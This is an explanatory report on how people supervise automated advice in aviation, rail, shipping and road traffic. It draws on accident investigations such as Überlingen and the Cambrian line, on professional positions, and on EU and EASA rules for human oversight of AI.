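Bedford's best example was a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather data showed, forcing 19 flights to Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. The FAA could test this by replaying that day's data to traffic managers who don't know the outcome and asking which of SMART's suggestions they would accept. The test would also have to include days when SMART predicted a storm that never came, since a tool that reroutes traffic at any sign of bad weather would also have avoided those 19 diversions.

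## What accident investigations show about people and automated advice

Accident investigations can show how a reviewer misses a bad recommendation, which the FAA's counts of the reroutes people accepted can't. Investigators reconstruct a single failure, often second by second, from recorders, radar data and interviews.

The systems in the four cases below all followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning, so the cases can't show how often machine-learning tools go wrong. But the people involved had to judge an automated output and act in time, much as someone supervising a machine-learning tool does.

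### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels near the town of Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The aircraft had been on crossing courses at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

Both aircraft carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of the controller. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals, alerts the crew to traffic, and then issues an instruction to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, which makes TCAS a form of decision support.

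Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from both aircraft's recorders. The table follows the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the crew obeys about two seconds later |
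| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed within three seconds that the TCAS instruction contradicted the controller's. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back on the control column, but the controller then repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew kept descending.

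The controller had worse information than either crew. He warned the Tupolev about traffic to its right, but the Boeing was on its left. He could learn of the TCAS instructions only if a crew reported them, and the Tupolev's crew never did.

Both aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet when they collided. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended as it did, they would have passed about 1,110 feet apart. The gap would have been the same if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller. If both crews had followed the same source of instructions, either source would probably have prevented the collision.

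The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew followed his instructions instead of those from TCAS. It also found deeper, organisational causes. International bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines had issued incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated having only one controller work during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

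### Why the TCAS instruction now comes first

In its analysis of TCAS, the BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure is for the crew to follow the system's instruction without delay, then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre, and the system only makes sense if crews everywhere comply.

At Überlingen, the two aircraft collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions. The controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say, so a question and an answer of that length each would have used about 16 of those seconds. The Boeing needed about 14 seconds from the TCAS instruction to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If the Tupolev had then needed as long to establish a climb, its crew would have had about six seconds left.

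Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, took the same view. It said that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, and one of its directors called for commonly enforced European rules, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. By 2025, the American regional airline PSA was training its pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicted with the controller's, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the United States accident investigator.

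The fix in this case was to give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's. Pilots still fly the aircraft, but they give up most of their discretion for the half-minute when they have the least time to use it. The drawback is that crews will normally obey a TCAS instruction even when it is wrong.

The case for that rule depends on features of TCAS that few decision-support tools share. TCAS coordinates both aircraft, so if one crew disobeys it, the other crew's correct response can lead to a collision. The BFU described it as "a last line of defence", according to FlightGlobal. A traffic manager reviewing tomorrow's reroutes has hours to ask questions, and rejecting one reroute doesn't usually make the others dangerous.

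### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

Trains on the Cambrian lines in Wales run without signals beside the track. A control computer in Machynlleth sends each train limits on how far and how fast it may go by radio, and a screen in the cab displays them. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force on the coastal branch to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

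According to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the United Kingdom's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the control computer restarted itself late on 19 October, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. A restart erased the temporary speed limits, and a second computer was supposed to send them again. This time it didn't, probably because its database was corrupted.

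After a restart, the signallers had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list before clicking a button to resume the service. But the piece of software that had failed also supplied the screen, which still showed the limits from before the restart, marked in green as correctly loaded. A software check that should have kept the button locked also failed.

Trains started running the next morning, and the first three drivers reported nothing. The fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. At that speed, a person at a crossing would have had six seconds' warning instead of the 16 they should have had. Nobody was hurt. The driver then reported a fault with the speed information in the cab.

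The signallers had the authority to hold every train, but nothing on their screen gave them a reason to. There were two faint clues. The green markers normally return one at a time after a restart, but that night they returned all at once, which the signallers' procedure didn't require them to watch for. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works, but neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained it.

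The designer, Ansaldo STS, had relied on the signallers' check to bring the system up to the required level of safety. The check could only do so if the screen got its data by a separate route, but the specifications never stated this explicitly. Some invented failure rates illustrate how much the protection depended on that route. Suppose the upload fails once in 1,000 restarts and an independent screen is wrong equally often. Both would fail together once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. If one fault caused both failures, they would happen together about once in 90 years.

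A French high-speed line that was to use similar equipment avoided the problem by storing temporary limits in memory that survives a restart, so nobody had to verify them afterwards. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the limits. This resembles Green's criticism of required human review, because the check made a weaker design acceptable. RAIB recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to verify the limits.

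The rules also required the drivers to read about temporary limits in weekly notices. But RAIB cautioned that staff rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, which may override what they remember from the notices.

### The Royal Majesty and its lost satellite signal

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had better sources of information than the Cambrian signallers, but used them too late. In June 1995, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

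The ship's position came from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. The NTSB found that about 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot kept following these estimates but no longer corrected for wind, current or waves, so wind and sea from the east-northeast gradually pushed the ship off its route.

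The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the designers hadn't programmed the autopilot to detect this. As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and was supposed to sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. As on the Cambrian line, the check was no longer independent once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, so the two positions could agree closely while both were miles from the ship's true position.

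The officers could still have found the error by other means. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, a possible sign of shallows. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. After the ship lurched, the master hurried back to the bridge. On a different scale, the radar showed the coast of Nantucket about 10 miles away, and Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, confirmed the ship's position.

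This looks like automation bias, but that doesn't mean the officers were unusually careless. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors inadequate international standards for training officers on electronic navigation and for designing, installing and testing such systems. The display looked normal even though the satellite signal was gone. A prominent warning would have given the officers a reason to compare the position with Loran-C.

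### Twenty-six seconds in Washington

An alarm sounded before the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport. The NTSB found that the controller spoke only to the helicopter's crew, and that the crew of the airliner, a regional jet, never received a warning from the tower. Scientific American, by contrast, reported that the controllers tried to notify both aircraft.

One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, on separate radio frequencies, so the two crews couldn't hear each other's messages. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, which was then 6.5 nautical miles away. It was one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The instructor on the helicopter said he could see the jet and asked for visual separation, in which pilots avoid another aircraft by watching it, and the controller agreed.

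The conflict alert started 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter, and about six seconds later he asked the crew of the accident helicopter whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds after that, he told them to pass behind it, but someone in their helicopter pressed a microphone button as he spoke and blocked most of the message. The crew replied that they had an aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation. The controller approved it 15 seconds before the collision.

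The controller asked a question when FAA rules called for a safety alert giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an instruction such as "turn left immediately". The NTSB concluded that such an alert to either crew could have averted the collision. If the controller had started speaking 20 seconds before impact and taken six seconds, the pilots would have had about 14 seconds to react. The NTSB attributes his decision to ask a question partly to workload, since that takes less thought than working out a position, a distance and a manoeuvre.

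The alert gave the controller little help with that choice. Three algorithms detect different kinds of conflict, but all three trigger the same sound and flashing letters, however serious the conflict is. Alerts were also common at the tower. In the half-hour before the accident, the alert tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio messages. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, so only about one in six would need attention.

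The controller also had reason to expect visual separation to work. Wilson (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that it had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing, especially under a high workload.

The jet had its own TCAS, which announced traffic about 20 seconds before the collision but never issued an instruction to climb. TCAS suppresses such instructions below 900 feet in a descent because they would often be unnecessary. The priority rule adopted after Überlingen therefore didn't help, because the crew had no instruction to follow. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could issue instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

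The NTSB put most weight on the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review that route, and the wider system's overreliance on visual separation, rather than on the alert or the controller's response. A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet from an airplane on that approach.

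### Which ability was missing

The four cases differ in which of the three abilities (anticipating, noticing and correcting in time) failed the people involved.

| Case | Anticipating | Noticing | Correcting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Missing: no clear common rule told crews whom the others would obey | The controller saw the conflict late; the Tupolev's crew saw the contradiction at once | Missing: 36 seconds to settle a contradiction |
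| Cambrian line | Nobody expected the screen to show old data | Missing: the screen showed every limit as loaded | Available: more than ten hours |
| Royal Majesty | The officers expected the position to be right | Missing in practice: other sources went unused | Available for most of the voyage |
| Washington | The controller expected the helicopter to keep clear | Late, and the alert didn't show how serious the conflict was | Barely available: 26 seconds |

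Independent data would have helped the Cambrian signallers, but an extra hour would not, because they would have been looking at the same green markers. At Überlingen, more data might have made things worse, because the Tupolev's crew already had two conflicting instructions and no agreed way to choose between them.

The responses to three of these accidents reduced the need for a person to catch an error at the last moment. Pilots now follow TCAS without first consulting the controller, and RAIB wanted the signallers' check to become unnecessary. After the Washington accident, Bedford told senators in *FAA Response to the NTSB Final Report on the DCA Accident* that in March 2026 the FAA had suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in busy airspace. Controllers there must now use radar to keep aircraft a defined distance apart. This gives controllers more work, but they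 do it earlier, while there is still time to correct a mistake.

To improve last-minute supervision, the NTSB also recommended alerts that reflect how serious a conflict is, followed by training in their use. By May 2026, the FAA was making progress on 19 of the NTSB's 35 recommendations, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026).

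### Why accident reports can't give a catch rate

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, so the person in the report has nearly always failed to prevent it. This would be true even if people caught almost every error. Suppose ten wrong recommendations get through and each causes an accident. Supervisors may have caught half of 20 wrong recommendations or 99% of 1,000, and the ten accident reports could look the same either way.

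Investigators learned of the Cambrian incident because the fourth driver reported a fault. If he had stayed silent like the first three, the limits might have stayed missing until a signaller next tried to enter one. Technicians restoring the service then failed to save the computer's logs, which the system later overwrote. The manufacturer had to build a replica in a laboratory, and RAIB could still only call the corrupted database the probable cause. A learned model that has changed since an incident could be even harder to reconstruct.

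Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator knows which of the evening's alerts came before a collision, whereas the Washington controller heard that alert as one more in a series.

Incident reports can fill part of the gap, since they cover events that ended safely. The NTSB found 85 reports from airline pilots about close calls with helicopters near Reagan National between February 2020 and October 2024, about 1.5 a month. But such reports leave out many encounters. According to tracking data from October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters there came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

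Neither figure measures the number of successful corrections. Pilots may not notice a close call, or may not report it. Many of the 390 encounters were probably uneventful, with pilots keeping clear by eye as planned. TCAS issued about 15 instructions a month near the airport, but it often issues them during normal flights, so not all of them prevented a collision.

The records could still have revealed the danger before anyone died. Bedford told the senators that the problem "was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it. The FAA had tracking data showing helicopters flying above their height limit and close to airplanes, but hadn't used it to monitor either problem. The weekly or monthly reviews that Gaube and colleagues describe could do this monitoring.

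A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, which the NTSB summarises, is the closest thing to a record of successful corrections. It examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 air traffic control facilities, regardless of how the events ended. In the airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases.

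Controllers evidently solve many conflicts before the software warns them, and accident reports would not show this. But the study started from alerts, so it can't show how many conflicts the software missed or how many controllers resolved so early that no alert sounded.

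## Professional positions, law and responsibility

The signallers in Machynlleth had the authority to hold every train, but nothing on their screen indicated that they should. Pilots, air traffic controllers, planners and lawmakers all want to avoid giving people authority without the information they need to know when to use it. They disagree about how much a machine should decide and who should be responsible for the result.

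### Pilots want options instead of a single answer

In their joint paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, and the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) argue that AI should only support the people who operate a flight. A cockpit tool should offer options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose one option or none, start the action, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

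ECA and IFALPA's best argument is that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff answer for the outcome, they should have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. If a pilot shared a decision with an AI system, it might be unclear who was liable, and the pilot might then choose whatever was easiest to defend. For example, if the software recommended airport A and the pilot slightly preferred airport B, the pilot might choose A because, after an accident, they could point to the recommendation, but would have to explain why if they had overridden it.

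Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the demand for options, since pilots who compared the airports themselves were less likely to overlook the traffic heading for Hanover.

The pilots' demand for a list of options suits urgent warnings less well. At Überlingen, reading a list instead of a single TCAS instruction would have taken some of the 36 seconds the crews had, and the two crews, choosing separately, could have chosen the same direction. The demand doesn't cover TCAS, which follows written rules, but it would cover a machine-learning system that did the same job.

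ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a person saw at any moment. Such a record would have helped on the Cambrian line, where the computer's logs were lost. Both groups consider "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. A strict reading of this position would exclude many neural networks, however well they performed in tests.

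They want professionals to consent collectively before anyone trains AI on their data, and they oppose using that data to discipline individuals. This also affects oversight, because staff who have to put their names to an override are more likely to give honest reasons if managers can't use those reasons against them.

### Controllers look at the whole room

In its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026), the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) proposes that regulators certify an AI tool as one part of a joint system. That system also includes the controllers, their procedures and their other equipment.

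An ordinary test of a tool that recommends turns would count how many conflicts it resolves. IFATCA would also want to know how the tool affects coordination and shift handovers. For example, an incoming controller may see a list of open recommendations without knowing that a colleague rejected two of them because of a storm. The test would also have to include failures, with clear fallback procedures and controllers trained to use them.

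The federation rejects what it calls "left over" design, in which automation does the routine work and people get the rare, complicated cases. Bainbridge objected to the same kind of design. The federation accepts extra workload from a new tool only if the tool tangibly improves safety. It also suspects that researchers expect too much of AI for keeping aircraft apart, and sees more potential in using AI to improve predictions and process speech and images.

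Testing the whole control room can reveal problems that separate tests miss, such as two tools that fail together. But it is expensive, and its results are harder to turn into a pass mark. For example, IFATCA wants to measure how well a team adapts to surprises, which is much harder than counting missed conflicts.

IFATCA argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully responsible for errors caused by opaque automation that they had no influence over. It wants to divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, regulators, air navigation providers and operators according to what each controls and knows. The pilots' organisations mainly want enough control to match their accountability, whereas IFATCA also wants controllers to be less accountable where they lack control.

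### The case for letting automation decide

SESAR's planners expect automation to take over more decisions during the next two decades. The strongest argument for this is capacity. If an airspace can hold only as much traffic as its controllers can monitor, requiring a person to approve every instruction keeps that limit in place however good the software becomes.

Suppose each flight in a sector needs six instructions and a controller takes 15 seconds to review each one. Reviewing then takes 90 seconds per flight, so the controller can handle at most 40 flights an hour, with no time for anything else. If the software handled half of the flights alone, the limit would rise to 80. These figures are invented. Faster software would not raise either limit, because the controller's reviewing time sets it.

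If automation becomes very reliable, reviewing each decision could also reduce safety. In the joint error model, even a skilled supervisor added errors to a very reliable system.

Both arguments depend on what happens when the automation fails. If the controller has to take back all 80 flights, the sector was never safe with more than 40. SESAR would need automation that can fail without returning every flight to the controller at once, or enough spare staff to take over. ECA told the aviation training publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that current technology is not mature enough for rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority.

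The two sides may have years to gather evidence. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at its Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050.

### What aviation professionals told EASA

EASA surveyed aviation professionals on eight hypothetical uses of AI, including a system that monitors a pilot's body for signs of overload and one that assigns airlines to terminals. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each use from 1 to 7. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports 231 valid responses, collected over three weeks ending in January 2024.

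The overall average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. The terminal case, which has little to do with safety, scored highest at 4.88. A case about teaming with an AI system came second at 4.71.

Respondents gave their lowest ratings to a case in which AI took over a controller's role. Comfort was only 3.62. They were convinced that controllers who no longer practised could not recover the situation manually if the technology failed. This fits the professional bodies' preference for support over replacement. At least 80% wanted regulation in every case that existing rules didn't cover.

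Berlenga also reports that 171 respondents, or 74%, rejected at least one case, although the summary of the same report gives two thirds. Each respondent had eight chances to object, so the average rejection rate per case could be much lower than 74%. If each of the 171 had rejected exactly one case, the average would be 9%. If rejections were independent and equally likely in every case, it would be about 16%.

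When asked about a case of teaming with AI, 34% of the professionals placed responsibility with the organisation that deploys the system and 13% with the person using it. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. They would therefore put much less of the burden on the user than current practice often does.

The sample limits what the survey can show about control rooms. EASA sent it to its own AI community and advertised it online, and 76% of respondents worked directly with AI systems. Controllers who had never used such a tool might answer differently.

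### What EASA proposes to require

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation.

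The table combines the proposal, as EASA explained it to Halldale, with the questions EASA suggested to aviation authorities in September 2026. The examples are invented.

| Subject | What EASA looks for | Example for a tool that recommends turns |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Users understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation calls for | The controller sees that the wind forecast is two hours old |
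| Override | A workable way to raise an alert, override the system and recover | The controller can reject a turn and still has the data to plan another |
| Training | Staff are prepared for the role they are expected to play | Simulator sessions include wrong recommendations |
| Monitoring | Measurable indicators, traceable records, and checks for misuse and declining performance | Engineers compare predicted gaps with actual ones every month |
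| Updates | No learning during operation; developers make changes offline through a controlled process | The tool follows the same model all month, so controllers can get to know it |

EASA has warned that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It told the authorities that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

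A controller who uses the same wind forecast as the tool can't verify that forecast independently, and one who has ten seconds can't verify a plan fully. A supplier could still be tempted to count these reviews as verification. On the Cambrian line, the signallers' check would not have counted as independent verification because their screen depended on the software they were checking.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026) applies EASA's earlier guidance on explanation to AI agents in a simulated copy of UK airspace. The agents' plans appear as flight strips, the records on which controllers note each flight's instructions. Experts can judge whether the plans make sense and use complete logs to look for deviations afterwards. Controllers can read a familiar format quickly, but they would still need to know whether the agent follows the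 plan on the strip.

In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and the advanced automation of Level 3. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in only after an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system does the monitoring.

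According to mefby, EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy the European Union's legal requirement for human oversight. Delegated oversight is the hardest to reconcile with that requirement. A second system may catch errors faster than a person could, but the law requires oversight by natural persons, so someone would at least have to design, check and answer for the second system.

### What Article 14 requires

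That legal requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and obliges their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
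- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

Most of these points help a supervisor notice or correct an error. They don't include anticipating the system's next recommendation, although a person who understands the system well may be able to. The article also doesn't specify how much time a supervisor must have to intervene, so a provider can supply a working override button but leave too few seconds to use it. The word "effectively" arguably rules this out, but a regulator would have to make that case.

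The duty to make supervisors aware of automation bias is weaker than it looks, because awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the bias did not reduce errors of omission. To show that oversight is effective, a provider would do better to measure how many planted errors the supervisors catch.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A road operator that gave the job to one overloaded employee would therefore risk breaching this duty even if the software met Article 14.

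### How the Act reaches transport

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as a high-risk use. Aviation, rail and shipping come under the Act mainly through their own laws.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's response is NPA 2025-07. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* uses the same formula in the 2026 amendments to aviation law.

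EASA can adapt the requirements to aviation because they only have to be "taken into account". This obligation covers only the part of the Act that sets requirements for the systems themselves, including Article 14. The deployers' duties in Article 26 are in a different part, so aviation law has to provide its own rules on who supervises a tool and what training they need.

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The resulting European Parliament and Council *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July. Law-firm summaries in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) list no change to Article 14 among the main amendments.

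| Area | How the high-risk duties apply | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic management | Directly, through Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Products under section A of Annex I, such as lifts | Directly, alongside product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Aviation | Through aviation rules | When those rules adopt them |
| Rail systems | Through EU rules on railway interoperability | When those rules adopt them |
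| Equipment on board ships | Through EU rules on marine equipment | When those rules adopt them |

The European Parliament gives August 2028 as the general date for safety components covered by sector laws, while Cuatrecasas ties it specifically to section A of Annex I. Aviation, rail and marine equipment are in section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, so a train dispatcher can't assume that Article 14 will protect them starting in August 2028.

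The marine equipment rules cover equipment carried on ships, and Annex III doesn't list ship traffic. A tool that advises operators in an onshore vessel traffic centre may therefore fall outside both.

According to Orrick, AI systems already on the market before December 2027 face the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A national road agency that installed a tool in November 2027 could therefore take almost three years to comply, while a private motorway company could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely without complying.

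The EU postponed the duties because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay leaves people without important safeguards for longer. Both points are reasonable. A company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but its staff may use the tool before the safeguards apply.

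### When a tool that only assists escapes the duties

A road traffic tool is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces the original definition, which covers any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 amendments narrow the first part, so that a component fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

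They also exclude systems used solely for non-safety-related assistance, optimisation, efficiency, convenience or quality control, as the law firm DLA Piper explains. But a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Leaving the decision to a person therefore does not by itself remove the duties.

Three hypothetical road tools show which systems may be covered. The first detects stopped vehicles in a tunnel and recommends closing a lane. Its purpose is safety, so it is covered even though an operator makes the decision. The second recommends diversions that shorten journeys. Its mistakes normally cause only delays, so it is probably not covered. The third recommends variable speed limits to keep traffic flowing. Its supplier may describe it as an efficiency tool, but a limit set too high in fog could cause a fatal crash.

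Supporters of the exemption can point to the burden of treating all three alike, since high-risk duties include documentation, record-keeping and formal assessment. If a diversion tool needs the same paperwork as a tunnel alarm, a small operator may do without the tool, and the authorities will have less time for the alarm. DLA Piper adds that the original wording left companies unsure when a function for performance or convenience became a safety component. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, written for the mobility sector, welcomes the amended framework as more proportionate and friendlier to innovation.

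The first objection is that the supplier can decide how to describe the tool's purpose. Operators may also come to use it for something else. A control room may buy a diversion tool to save time, then come to rely on it as the main way to keep traffic away from an accident, without anyone reconsidering the tool's status.

It is also unclear whether a failure should count as dangerous if a human supervisor is expected to catch it. Suppose a tool makes 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, each of them dangerous if followed. A supplier who assumes that operators catch 95% of them expects one to get through and may call the tool harmless. If operators actually catch 60%, eight get through. The exemption would then depend on operators' ability to catch errors, which Article 14 is meant to secure, and operators would lose that article's protection because the supplier had assumed they didn't need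 it. Green makes a similar criticism of using human review to justify weak systems.

A safer test would be based on what happens if the operator follows the wrong advice. Under that test, the diversion tool would usually remain exempt, but the speed-limit tool would not. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's June 2026 draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems also discuss the role of human oversight.

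Cuatrecasas notes that the Act still requires providers and deployers of an exempt tool to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the revised duty doesn't require any particular level. EDRi counts this duty among the safeguards that have been weakened. An operator who receives a short online course may know what machine learning is without knowing when the diversion tool tends to fail.

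### What the law expects of dispatchers, captains and ships' masters

Under Part 121 of the United States federal aviation regulations, which covers scheduled airlines, the captain and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for planning a flight before departure, delaying it and releasing it. They may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

After departure, the dispatcher must monitor the flight, pass on information needed for its safety, and cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it can't continue safely as planned. The captain is in command during the flight and has final authority over the aircraft.

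The duties of the dispatcher and the captain don't change when software such as Flyways suggests the route. Both must still believe that the flight is safe. Each flight therefore has two reviewers with different information, since the dispatcher can compare many flights and the captain can see the weather ahead. But the captain may assume that the dispatcher has checked a route when the dispatcher accepted it from the software without checking.

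Maritime law traditionally relies on one person, the master. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. By 2023, its working groups had agreed that a human master must be responsible for such a ship at every level of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO planned a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one from 2032.

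The principle prevents a shipowner from claiming that nobody was in charge. It doesn't settle how quickly a master on shore must be able to understand a situation and act, or how many other tasks the master may have. Because large ships respond slowly, a master who can send a command instantly may still be too late. The right to intervene would then make the master responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent.

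### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, even though they may have had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

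One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. The pilots made mistakes, but public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped the pilots' skills and their situation.

Elish chose cases to explain how blame can shift, so they don't show how often it does. The outcomes of other accidents vary. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, but the NTSB also criticised Uber's safety planning and driver supervision. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company, three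 of them managers.

The main reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. If responsibility is spread among a designer, a manufacturer, a regulator and an employer, each may assume another has checked. A named dispatcher who has to sign a release has a clear reason to check the route.

Experimental evidence supports this reply up to a point. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what people are accountable for, and an airline that holds dispatchers accountable mainly for fuel costs shouldn't expect them to look harder for storms.

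Holding supervisors accountable can make them more attentive, but it does not give them information or time they lack. The threat of prosecution would not have made the Cambrian signallers' screen show the missing speed limits. That threat might even lead supervisors to follow doubtful advice if following the software is easier to defend than overriding it.

An employer can preserve a supervisor's incentive to check the software's suggestions without holding the supervisor responsible for everything. When software suggests a route, for example, the dispatcher could be responsible for comparing it with the current storm map, the supplier for the accuracy it promised, and the airline for giving each dispatcher time to check. A dispatcher who skipped the map would clearly be at fault, but if the map and the route used the same wrong forecast, blaming the dispatcher would not help prevent the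 next error.

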